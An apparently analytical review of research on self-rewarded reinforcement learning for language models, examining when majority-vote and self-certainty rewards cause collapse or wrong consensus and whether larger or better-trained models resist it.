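Ding didn't have the computing power to test a pretrained language model and instead used a small Transformer, the type of network language models are built on. It has two layers and reads six digits. The correct answer is X if the first three digits add up to more than the last three, and Y otherwise. Ding first trained the network briefly with labels, to imitate a partly competent base model, and then switched to majority votes.

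The plain network behaved much like the language models. One version, which started at 82% accuracy, collapsed in none of six runs with 16 training problems but in all six with 512 or more. In the runs that collapsed, its majority-vote reward reached at least 0.999 while its accuracy on new problems fell to 50%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the network less confident without changing its parameters, made collapse more common.

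Ding used a second architecture to test whether the shared push causes collapse. It runs the network twice, once with the two halves of the input exchanged, and uses the difference between the outputs, so any parameter change that favours X on every input cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, including those that started with very low confidence. Ding then put a shared bias back in. When it was at least as strong as each problem's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is the strongest evidence for the mechanism because Ding removed the suspected cause and then restored it, although it comes from a tiny network with only two answers.

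The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before the label-free training and fed them into the simulation. For each of 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size, the simulation predicted whether most runs would collapse. It was right for 71% of them, while predicting collapse every time would have been right for 73%. The forecasts ranked the risks well. Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, 87% of the time they assigned the higher risk to the run that collapsed. But 43 of the 44 wrong predictions were in the dangerous direction, forecasting stability for combinations that collapsed.

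The most confident plain network started with 89% accuracy and almost no problems inside the window, so the theory predicted essentially no growth of a common push, but the network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. At higher temperatures, the same network collapsed in 35 and 38 of 42 runs. Confidence therefore clearly reduced the risk of collapse, but fell far short of providing the immunity seen in the simulations.

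The theory treats the couplings as fixed, but training changes them, which explains some of the missed collapses in the other architecture. In the plain networks, the couplings changed fairly little, and Ding does not explain the failures there. Plausible contributors are an uneven mix of initial answers in small training sets and shared directions other than the bias towards one answer.

Those other directions mattered when Ding tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for keeping X and Y equally common in each batch. Seven of eight runs collapsed to one answer without the bonus. None of the 24 runs with a large enough bonus did, but their accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks had become confident in an arbitrary rule that happened to give a balanced mix of answers but had almost nothing to do with the task. This was wrong consensus rather than same-answer collapse, so someone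 checking only for a repeated answer would have missed it.

### Confidence, correctness and model size

The formula for N_c does not take correctness into account. A problem the model answers wrongly 80% of the time is just as far outside the window as one it answers correctly 80% of the time, and it resists a common push just as well. In the stable populations in Ding's simulations, a fifth of the majority votes were wrong at the start. No majority answer changed, so the same fifth were wrong at the end, and the model was more confident in them. He and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a language model on 32 problems, chosen because almost all the initial votes were wrong but well supported. The training caused no general collapse.

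If stronger models are more confident, this theory gives a reason to expect less same-answer collapse from them, but no reason to expect less wrong consensus. Even the reduction in collapse depends on how confident the model is on the problems it trains on, and people tend to give stronger models harder problems. By this formula, a strong model that is undecided on many of its training problems is no safer from collapse than a weak model that is undecided on equally many in an easier set.

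The coupling between problems, meaning how much training on one changes the model's output on others, is a larger unknown. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured it in five language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a training step on one problem changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step on a different problem did. In batches of 64 or more, each problem contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. Training a real model on one problem therefore strongly affects its output on others.

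But that coupling helped at the stage they examined. Updates based on correct answers shared a direction across problems, while the errors introduced by wrong votes were no more aligned than random rewards would be, so the errors largely cancelled. On 76 problems where the majority was wrong, a batch update based on the votes still made correct answers more likely in 82% of cases. This helps explain why accuracy rises at first, but it doesn't rule out Ding's mechanism later in training. The alignment measurements cover only the untrained model and steps 10 and 20, and the push towards a common answer is supposed to begin as noise.

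Ding's theory also allows for helpful coupling, where sharpening one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, so the problems leave the window sooner. In the simulations with λ = 0.1, adding helpful coupling half as strong prevented collapse with as many as 32,768 problems. But this coupling protects the answers the model already prefers, whether or not they are correct.

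Nobody has measured how either kind of coupling changes with model size. The five models that Wilson and colleagues studied don't reveal a trend because they also differ in family, instruction tuning, and number of usable problems. A larger network might have more room to treat problems separately, which would lower λ, or it might rely more on general features that affect every answer, which would raise it. Since N_c depends on λ², a threefold increase in λ would cancel the ninefold benefit of raising a from 0.5 to 1.0.

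## Do better-trained models last longer before collapse?

Among models of similar size, the better-trained ones usually last longer under self-rewarded training, though there are exceptions. Several comparisons of published models show this pattern, and one study retrained a model on which majority-vote training had failed, after which the method worked. Nearly all of the evidence concerns total collapse or falling test scores, so it is much more relevant to the forecast of delay than to the forecast of wrong consensus.

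### Models of the same size

He and colleagues trained two pairs of models on DAPO-17k with majority votes. The smaller pair were both 1.5-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a base model, which learned mainly by predicting text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also had supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce example solutions from DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1. The base model's reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200, while the fine-tuned model's stayed above 0.8 for the whole run. In the larger pair, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, improved on the tests at first and collapsed later.

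Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found a similar contrast without using votes. They tried five rewards based on a solution's length, the model's certainty, or both. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions, got worse from the start under all five. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's solutions, made modest gains under some. Since every method eventually collapsed, they stopped each successful run at its peak validation accuracy. Their result shows that the better-trained model could improve, but not how long the improvement lasted.

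The 1.5B comparison has three limitations. DeepSeek built its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so that model had extra mathematical pre-training as well as training on R1's solutions. The default run is also a single pass through DAPO-17k, or about 270 steps, so it would not have shown a collapse at step 400. Finally, a reward accuracy of just over 0.8 means that almost a fifth of the samples get the wrong reward, so the consensus could easily be wrong on particular problems.

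It isn't clear from these pairs which property of the better-trained models protects them. In both of He and colleagues' pairs, the base model started with higher entropy, meaning it was less confident. In Ding's theory, low confidence makes same-answer collapse more likely whether or not the model's answers are correct. He and colleagues emphasise how well confidence matches correctness, but fine-tuning on good solutions probably both raises confidence and improves that match.

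Wilson and colleagues measured how well training on self-certainty aligns with training on true answers, adjusting for the length of solutions. The alignment was 0.97 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but 0.79 and 0.76 for Llama Instruct models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Confidence therefore seems to be a better guide to correctness in the Qwen model, although the Llama models also differ in having been instruction-tuned.

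### Training stage and generation

A wider comparison of 11 models by He and colleagues shows that extra training doesn't always help. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the majority-vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the maths-specialised model and for DeepSeek's distilled one. The reward reached 1.0 by step 180 for the base model, and about as early for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, even though it had been instruction-tuned.

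The Llama models followed a different order. All of them collapsed, the base model first, then the maths-specialised version, the Tulu version and finally Meta's Instruct version. Meta's Instruct version therefore lasted longest among the Llama models, while instruction tuning had no visible benefit among the Qwen models. The content of the training probably matters more than the number of stages, and He and colleagues point to the lack of mathematical alignment in Qwen's Instruct model. That doesn't explain why the Llama Instruct model outlasted the Llama model specialised in maths.

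A steady majority-vote reward of 0.3 to 0.6 also means the samples still disagree a good deal. The two stable Qwen models may have been sharpening more slowly, in which case they could have collapsed too in longer runs.

Newer generations of models look steadier. The majority-vote reward rose more gradually in Qwen3-1.7B-Base than in the Qwen2.5 models, and He and colleagues think better-calibrated confidence is the likely reason. *Two is better than one* (2026), which tested self-certainty rewards on the same Qwen3 model, reports a sustained decline instead of an abrupt collapse. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, peaked at 76.0% at step 40, fell to 56.6% by step 120, and ended at 61.5%. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 62.6% but was below the untrained model's 52.8% from step 180 onward.

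The decline did not appear on every test. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the same model's score rose from 36.5% before training to 38.8% at step 200. Someone who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that training had worked. This is limited evidence that a slower failure can also be harder to notice, even when the failure isn't wrong consensus.

### The Model Collapse Step

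He and colleagues measured the timing of collapse with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority-vote training. They proposed using it to choose a base model for ordinary reinforcement learning, reasoning that a model that takes longer to collapse when trained on its own majority votes will also learn more from true answers.

To test this, they measured how much each of seven base models improved on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO-17k with true answers. They also tried a predictor that needs no training, the gap between the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts and its average single-attempt accuracy. The table's values come from their figure, with the bars matched to the legend in order. The value for Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with the failure by step 40 in the separate comparison of pairs.

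| Base model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from true answers (points) | Gap between 256 attempts and one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

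Models that lasted longer gained at least as much as those that collapsed sooner. The correlation between the Model Collapse Step and the gains is 0.91, and it is 0.94 among the five Qwen models alone, so the pattern is more than a difference between families. The gap in the last column has a correlation of 0.81 with the gains. With only seven models, the difference between 0.91 and 0.81 could easily be chance, so these data don't establish that the Model Collapse Step is the better predictor. The gains are also coarse, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and 3.96 points is little more than one problem.

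Better training did not delay collapse for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the table. It collapsed 61 steps before the general model of the same size, despite being trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. In the comparison of training stages, however, it was one of the two stable Qwen models. The two results can't come from the same run, because reward accuracy below 1% requires almost every sample to agree on a wrong answer, which would bring the majority-vote reward close to 1. The two experiments probably used different settings, such as the number of problems per step.

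The collapse step depends on the training settings. He and colleagues also measured the Model Collapse Step in a faster configuration that divides each batch into many small updates. The seven models then collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues don't identify the model behind each value, but three models collapsed by step 22, whereas only two had collapsed before step 160 under the default settings. At least one model therefore went from lasting 160 steps or more to 22 at most. He and colleagues describe the ranking as relatively stable, which may be enough for choosing a base model but is weaker support for treating the collapse step as a fixed property of a model.

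The fast version used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers. He and colleagues add that it needs no true answers, but this applies only to the training, because tracking reward accuracy still requires an answer key for at least a sample of the problems.

### A threshold that partial failure never reaches

Suppose a model comes to give the same answer every time to each of the 17,000 problems in its training set, and 1,700 of those answers are wrong. Its reward accuracy is 0.9 and will stay there for as long as its answers don't change. It has no Model Collapse Step, so by this measure it outranks every model in the table. Even if half of its answers were wrong, its reward accuracy would be 0.5, fifty times the threshold.

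The Model Collapse Step therefore can't distinguish a model that stays right for longer from one that avoids same-answer collapse but settles into wrong consensus. It would rise in either case, so a higher value wouldn't show whether greater capability had delayed failure or hidden it.

The 1% threshold can even miss same-answer collapse. If a model answers 1 to everything and 1 happens to be correct for 2% of the problems, reward accuracy levels off at 2% and never falls below the threshold. This evidently didn't happen in the seven runs, which all fell below 1%, but it could happen with a training set in which a few small numbers are common answers.

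### Is the advantage about Qwen?

Five of the seven models in the table are from the Qwen family, and the other two collapsed earliest. One possible reason is contamination. If Qwen's pre-training text included some of the competition problems and their answers, the Qwen models could vote correctly on them from memory and so stay accurate for longer. Comparing several families doesn't rule this out, since Llama might look weaker only because its training text contained less of the same material.

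Zhang and colleagues partly checked for memorisation by testing on AIME 2026, which came out after all their models were released. With a reward that only penalises length, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 9.2% to 36.7%, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 7.1% to 14.4%. Memorised test answers can't explain these gains. Memorised training problems could still have helped, although a length penalty doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

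These gains may also overstate how much reasoning improved. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 67.9% on MATH500, below Qwen3-1.7B's 70.2%, even though it is the stronger model. Plausibly, its long solutions often reached the length limit before giving an answer, and training it to write shorter ones let it finish. The check therefore weakens the case that contamination explains the test scores, but it doesn't show why Qwen's training is more stable.

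### The same model on different subjects

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, maths-specialised Qwen2.5 models and Llama Instruct models on mathematics, on science problems, and on artificial puzzles about graphs and grids, which are rare in ordinary training text. For each model, they kept only the problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, and they spread the selection across those levels of difficulty. The models therefore began with broadly similar accuracy on their own training sets, whereas a weaker model would have found DAPO-17k harder.

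The models still differed widely. When rewarded by majority vote on 1,024 problems, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, on both maths and science. The others failed, although Qwen2.5-3B made gains on science before it collapsed. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting, including those where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did well with majority votes. So a strong prior can be enough for training to succeed with one self-generated reward but not with another.

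The evidence on the graph tasks comes mainly from training with true answers and with deliberately corrupted ones. Each corrupted answer was the model's own most common wrong answer, which imitates a mistaken vote. On maths and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers corrupted. On the graph tasks, the Qwen model deteriorated once half of the answers were wrong, as Llama did on maths and science. A model's prior is therefore partly specific to a subject, and a ranking based on competition maths might not hold in other subjects.

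Llama's training reward on maths rose at nearly the same rate no matter how many answers were wrong. The model learned its own common errors about as easily as the correct answers. A reward curve from self-rewarded training on such a model would show little about whether the votes were correct.

Rahman and colleagues link these failures to how quickly a model saturates, meaning the first step at which its training reward reaches 99% of the maximum. When they trained on eight maths problems with correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B after 170 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after 55. By then, accuracy on MATH500 had risen by about 30 points in each Qwen model but by only 11 in Llama. Because the training answers were correct, rapid saturation here wasn't collapse, but the models that saturated quickly were also generally the ones that did badly when trained on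 wrong answers or on votes.

### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama, which saturated rapidly, produced more varied maths solutions than Qwen throughout training, so it is unlikely to have failed because it lacked variety to learn from. The two models differed in reasoning faithfulness, which means that the written steps contain what is needed to justify the final answer and are consistent with it. In the problem about perfect squares, a solution that counts eight suitable roots and answers 8 is faithful. One that counts nine roots and still answers 8 gets the same reward, but its reasoning doesn't lead to its answer.

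They had another language model sort solutions into aligned, partially aligned and misaligned, and checked a few of its judgements by hand. On maths, a much smaller share of Llama's correct solutions was faithful. They think Llama memorised answers to the training problems, which raised its reward without teaching it anything useful for new ones.

This also suggests why faithfulness might matter when the reward comes from a vote. If the reasoning determines the answer, training can't easily make a model's answers agree without making its reasoning agree too. If the answer depends only weakly on the reasoning, training can change the final answer alone, as in the science run where sound calculations all ended with the answer 0. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

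Faithfulness by itself separates the models only on maths. On science nearly all the models had high rates, and on the graph tasks Llama's rate was comparable to Qwen's. The variety of a model's faithful solutions was a better predictor across all three subjects. This combined measure fits every reported case, but there are few cases, and the result would be more convincing if faithfulness alone had predicted them all.

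### Retraining a model that had failed

The strongest evidence that training delays or prevents failure comes from Rahman and colleagues, who changed the training of a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Base, before applying reinforcement learning. Comparisons between Qwen and Llama can't isolate a cause because the families differ in architecture, pre-training text, fine-tuning and possibly exposure to the benchmarks.

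Rahman and colleagues varied both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. They continued pre-training some copies of the model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. All the copies then had supervised fine-tuning on the same 43,500 maths problems, with full reasoning traces for half the copies and final solutions without the intermediate reasoning for the other half. The researchers also included Meta's Instruct version for comparison. The table shows the results of majority-vote training on maths.

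| Continued pre-training | Fine-tuning | Result on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No | Final solutions only | No improvement, or worse |
| No | Reasoning traces | Modest gains |
| Yes | Final solutions only | No substantial gains |
| Yes | Reasoning traces | Largest gains on every test shown |
| Meta's Instruct version | Meta's own | No improvement, or worse |

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces led to larger gains under majority voting, and continued pre-training increased this effect. Without the traces, the 52 billion extra tokens of pre-training achieved little, so the quantity of training can't be the whole explanation. The result also eases the concern about contamination. The pre-training text may have contained some test problems, but both copies trained on it had the same exposure and practised on the same fine-tuning problems, and only the one that learned from reasoning traces made substantial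 gains.

The fine-tuning on traces also raised faithfulness, as Rahman and colleagues had predicted, but it changed other things too. The copies trained on traces got almost four times as much fine-tuning text, about 1 billion tokens against 0.27 billion, and learned to write much longer solutions. They may also have started with more accurate votes or better-calibrated confidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasoning traces can rescue majority-vote training, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the reason.

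The rescue also depended on correct answers, because Rahman and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the right one. The model could learn from its own votes only after learning from tens of thousands of checked solutions. For problems that nobody can check, the checked solutions would have to come from easier problems or another subject, and the experiment doesn't test whether that would be enough.

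Finally, the intervention covers one 3B model on one subject, and it measures test gains within a fixed period rather than the time to collapse. A standard run in this study lasts 496 updates, which would have been too short to show the collapse of Qwen2.5-3B on science.

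## Do larger models last longer than smaller ones?

Few experiments compare how long models of different sizes last under self-rewarded training, and their results conflict. In the most direct comparison, He and colleagues trained 11 models on DAPO-17k using majority votes as the reward. The smaller model lasted longer in both families where they compared sizes. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable significantly longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and OctoThinker-3B, a maths-specialised Llama model, outlasted OctoThinker-8B by about 40 steps.

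If greater capability delayed collapse, the larger model in each pair should have lasted longer. Both models trained on the same problems, which the larger one presumably found easier, so it should have started with more correct votes. He and colleagues suggest that a larger model's extra capacity makes it more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels, so it converges on a degenerate answer sooner. This is their interpretation of the training curves, which they did not test with an experiment.

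### Two pairs that point the other way

The same paper contains evidence that larger models do not always collapse sooner. In its Model Collapse Step results, the larger model lasted longer in two more comparisons within a model family.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Which lasted longer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Smaller | No exact figure |
| OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B | Smaller | About 40 steps |
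| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Larger | 24 steps (221 and 245) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Larger | 103 steps (280 and 383) |

He et al. write that smaller models consistently outperform larger ones, but the last two rows don't fit that claim. If all four rows were comparable, the Qwen3 models would collapse in the order 4B, 1.7B, 8B, which shows no consistent trend with size.

But the rows may not be comparable. For the first two, He and colleagues judged stability from the training curves, whereas the Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model could start to deteriorate early and still take a long time to get that low. The number of problems per step may also differ, since the paper's default is 64 but its compute estimate for the Model Collapse Step uses 32.

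Shafayat and colleagues' 14B model also outlasted their 7B one on MATH, but size wasn't the only difference between them.

### The settings came from tuning the 1.7B model

He and colleagues chose the settings for all 11 models by tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That gives the 1.7B model an advantage over the 4B model, possibly a large one, because the settings greatly affect when collapse occurs. The next table shows the results for the 1.7B model with majority votes. Except in the last row, each change starts from the default of eight samples per problem, a mini-batch size of 64 and no drift penalty.

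| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Mini-batch size of 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 samples per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 samples per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| Default | No collapse in one pass, about 270 steps |
| Drift penalty of 0.005 | Collapse delayed by about 40 steps |
| Most stable combination | Collapse at around 1,000 steps |

The mini-batch size is the number of problems in each parameter update. At every step, the model samples solutions to 64 problems and the program counts the votes. A mini-batch size of 64 gives one update before the model samples again, while a size of 1 gives 64 updates from the same samples. By the last of these, the samples and votes come from a model 63 updates old. He and colleagues attribute the rapid collapse to these stale rewards.

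Part of the contrast comes from the number of updates in each step. Twenty steps with a mini-batch size of 1 contain 1,280 updates, slightly more than the 1,000 or so in the longest run. But the model had seen only about 1,300 problems by then, compared with 64,000 in the longest run, so the small-batch updates were still much more harmful per problem. Which run lasted longer could therefore depend on whether we count steps, updates or problems.

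A setting can also affect some models much more than others, as the faster Model Collapse Step runs showed, so one that suits a 1.7B model might not suit a 4B model. The tuning left out the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Practitioners usually lower it for larger models, but here all the models had the same default.

This problem is less serious for the OctoThinker pair, since He and colleagues did not tune the settings on either model. Still, the 3B model is closer in size to the model they used for tuning. The 40-step gap is also no larger than the delay from the drift penalty, which they considered too small to be worth the extra memory and instability.

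A fairer test would tune each model separately, repeat the runs with several random seeds, and compare each model's best result. Using a reward that is less sensitive to the settings would take less compute. One such reward is self-certainty, which the mini-batch size and number of samples hardly affected for the 1.7B model. But it also improved the model less, so there would be smaller gains to compare.

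### A larger gain is not a longer life

Several papers report that larger models gain more from self-rewarded training. This could be true even if larger models collapse sooner. Suppose a small model gains 10 points by step 300 and loses them all by step 900, while a large one gains 20 points by step 100 and loses them all by step 400. A researcher who stops training at step 100 will conclude that size helps, but by step 400 only the small model is still better than when it started.

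Peak gain and time to collapse can move in opposite directions even for a single model. When He and colleagues raised the 1.7B model's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, which makes its solutions more varied, the model stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak.

The main evidence for larger gains comes from *TTRL*, in which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on the test problems, using majority votes instead of the correct answers. They sampled 64 solutions per problem for the vote and used 32 of them for the update. They trained a separate copy of each model on each test. The Qwen averages in the table cover AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Llama averages leave out GPQA, which has no reported result for the 3B model.

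| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.5% | 41.0% | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.1% | 54.9% | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 48.5% | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4% | 51.1% | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.1% | 35.4% | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.5% | 35.3% | 9.8 |

The larger Qwen model gained more in both pairs, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that their method scales naturally with size. Among the Llama models, the 3B model gained more than the 8B model and ended level with it, though the two belong to slightly different releases.

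The averages also make the Qwen results look clearer than they are. About three-quarters of the 7B maths model's advantage over the 1.5B one comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On MATH-500 the smaller model gained slightly more, 40.3 points against 36.7, though it had more room to improve.

Before training, the 32B model scored lower than the 7B model on MATH-500, at 55.8% against 60.5%. It is unlikely to have had less mathematical ability, so its low score probably reflects trouble with the format or with finishing within the 3,072-token limit. Some of its larger gain may therefore come from recovering ability it already had. After training, it averaged only 2.6 points more than the 7B model, despite having more than four times as many parameters.

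### Why larger models might gain more

Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that larger models produce more accurate votes. They also observe that a weaker model's scattered errors can make its rewards more accurate. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its votes were correct, but its reward accuracy was 92%. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its samples.

The model solved about 13% of these problems in a single attempt, so a rule that gave every solution a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, close to the vote's 92%. Unlike that rule, the vote was useful because it sometimes picked out the rare correct solutions. High reward accuracy on a hard test is therefore weak evidence of how much a model can learn. The two observations are also compatible, since a stronger model could vote correctly more often but, when its vote is wrong, give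 the wrong reward to more of its samples.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) provide a more useful comparison in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, because they trained two sizes of model both with and without true answers. Their method, Intuitor, uses the model's self-certainty as the only reward. They applied the same settings to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, using 7,500 MATH problems with 128 problems per update.

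| Accuracy on MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.0% | 54.4% |
| Self-certainty, after 10 steps | 36.8% | 61.8% |
| Self-certainty, final | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| True answers, after 10 steps | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| True answers, final | 56.0% | 63.6% |

Here the 1.5B model gained 44 points and the 3B model only 7. But the 1.5B model had at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of its gain came from learning to give a proper answer. The gap between training with the self-generated reward and training with true answers is a better measure of the reward's quality, and it was similar for both models, at 3.0 points for the 1.5B and 2.4 for the 3B.

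Trained with self-certainty as its reward, the 3B model had made its whole gain by step 10. Its accuracy then slipped from 61.8% to 61.2% on MATH500 and from 81.1% to 79.2% on GSM8K. When trained with true answers, it kept improving on both. The 1.5B model kept improving even with self-certainty. We'd expect this if larger models use up the benefit of self-rewarded training sooner, but the 3B model's declines are small enough to be noise, and the 1.5B model had an easier task, since it was learning to stop writing nonsense.

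Zhao and colleagues also report consistent gains for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and for Qwen3-14B, and conclude that the method scales to larger models. Like Zuo and colleagues' results, these gains don't show how long the models would have remained stable.

### The 32B runs were short

The largest model in any of these self-rewarded experiments is Qwen2.5-32B, and Zuo and colleagues report no collapse in it. Their runs were too short, and their datasets too small, for this to be good evidence that size protects a model. They trained for 80 episodes on AIME 2024 and 10 on MATH-500. If an episode is one pass through the test set, each model worked on 2,400 AIME problems or 5,000 MATH-500 problems, counting repeats. Shafayat and colleagues' 7B model took between 6,400 and 9,600 problems just to reach its peak on DAPO.

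Small models can also be stable on small datasets. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and both the majority-vote reward and the true reward rose and then levelled off. The stability of a 32B model on 30 problems therefore doesn't show that larger models last longer.

MATH-500 is a slightly harder test, since He and colleagues' 1.7B model failed in every run on 512 DAPO problems. But those runs covered about 19,200 problems, counting repeats, almost four times as many as Zuo and colleagues' runs on MATH-500, and the DAPO problems are harder.

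In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model for one pass through each of four datasets. It clearly deteriorated on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but on MATH and DAPO it was still stable or improving when the pass ended. A comparison that stopped every run after 8,000 problems could have missed the deterioration. To establish whether the 32B model lasts longer than the 7B one, someone would have to train both on a large dataset until at least one failed.

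### Larger models trained with an external reward

Other experiments show larger gains at larger sizes, and some use far bigger models, but their rewards come from outside the model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write programming problems and then solve them. For example, the model might propose a short program and an input. Python runs the program to get the true output, and the model has to predict that output. The model is rewarded for correct predictions and for proposing problems that it solves only some of the time.

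Versions of this system with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The system resembles self-rewarded training in that no person supplied any problems or answers. But Python determines which answers are correct, so the model can't earn a reward by consistently giving the same wrong answer.

If larger models gain more even when every reward is correct, they may gain more from majority voting because they are better at learning from any reasonable reward, rather than because their votes are better. Intuitor's results are consistent with this, since the 1.5B and 3B models ended about equally far behind the versions trained on true answers.

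In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two much larger models, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (7.4 billion in the smaller model, 63 billion in the larger). After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 16 to 22 points higher on all six mathematics tests they gave to both.

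The models in this paper trained without worked solutions to imitate, but their reward still depended on reference answers. At first a program compared the model's answer with the reference, and for harder problems another language model made the comparison. The training was therefore not self-rewarded, though the paper's description of it as free of human-annotated data could make it sound like the largest self-rewarded run so far.

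The 104B model also collapsed in some experiments, even though it had reference answers. Training of this kind often uses one program to generate solutions and another to compute the updates, and tiny numerical differences between the programs can make them assign different probabilities to the same token. In one run these differences grew until training collapsed within about 800 steps. A partial fix delayed the collapse to around step 2,700, and a more thorough correction kept the run stable.

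A large model can therefore collapse for reasons unrelated to wrong votes. Before attributing the earlier collapse of Qwen3-4B-Base or OctoThinker-8B to wrong votes, we'd want to see the same model remain stable when trained on the same problems with true answers. On DAPO-17k, He and colleagues ran that comparison for seven models, but not for these two.

### Sensitivity or speed?

A simpler explanation for why a larger model might collapse sooner is that it learns faster. Tang and colleagues found that their 1-trillion-parameter model learned more from each example than the 104B one. If a larger model also learns more from each vote, it will sharpen in fewer steps and could go through the same rise and fall more quickly, without being any more sensitive to wrong labels. Similarly, when they compared training algorithms on the 104B model, the ones that raised the reward fastest were also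 the least stable.

One way to separate these explanations is to train both sizes on the same fixed answers, some of them wrong. Rahman and colleagues used deliberately wrong answers like this to compare model families. If larger models are more sensitive to wrong answers, they should end up less accurate than smaller ones as the proportion of wrong answers rises. If they only learn faster, they should reach their final accuracy sooner but not end up worse.

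Researchers could also compare models by how far each has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, instead of by the number of training steps. If two models start to fail at a similar KL divergence but after different numbers of steps, they probably differ mainly in how quickly they move away from their starting points.

Ding's theory suggests a third test, which is to find how many problems it takes to make the 4B model collapse. In the theory, a higher learning rate makes collapse happen in fewer steps but hardly changes this critical number, because it multiplies both the sharpening on each problem and the shared push towards one answer. Stronger coupling would lower the number. The 1.7B model in He et al. was stable with 128 problems and failed with 512. If the 4B model started with similar confidence in its answers but failed with 128 problems, that would suggest stronger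 coupling. If its critical number were also between 128 and 512, faster learning would be the more likely explanation.

Similar starting confidence matters because a fixed dataset is usually easier for the larger model, which should help it last longer. Some self-rewarded systems remove this advantage. In R-Zero, described by He and colleagues, one model writes problems for another to solve, and the solver learns from its own majority votes. The writer's reward is highest for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident. A more capable solver would then get harder problems instead of becoming more confident. Under Ding's theory, a solver of any size would stay in the range where a shared push can grow.

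## Do stronger models agree on wrong answers more often?

Stronger models don't consistently agree on wrong answers for a larger share of all questions than weaker models do. But these agreed-on wrong answers usually make up a larger share of their errors, because scattered mistakes disappear faster than repeated ones. Researchers can measure both shares before any self-rewarded training, and the two support different forecasts.

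### One table, two forecasts

Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each answer the same 100 questions many times. In the last row of this invented table, the most common answer is wrong, but only a few samples share it.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right by consensus | 50 | 85 |
| Wrong by consensus | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong without consensus | 40 | 5 |

The stronger model reaches a wrong consensus no more often than the weaker one, with 10 cases each. Its consensus is right 89% of the time (85 of 95), up from 83% (50 of 60), but 67% of its errors are consistent (10 of 15), up from 20% (10 of 50). Someone who expects capability to delay collapse can cite the first increase, while someone who expects it to hide the failure can cite the second.

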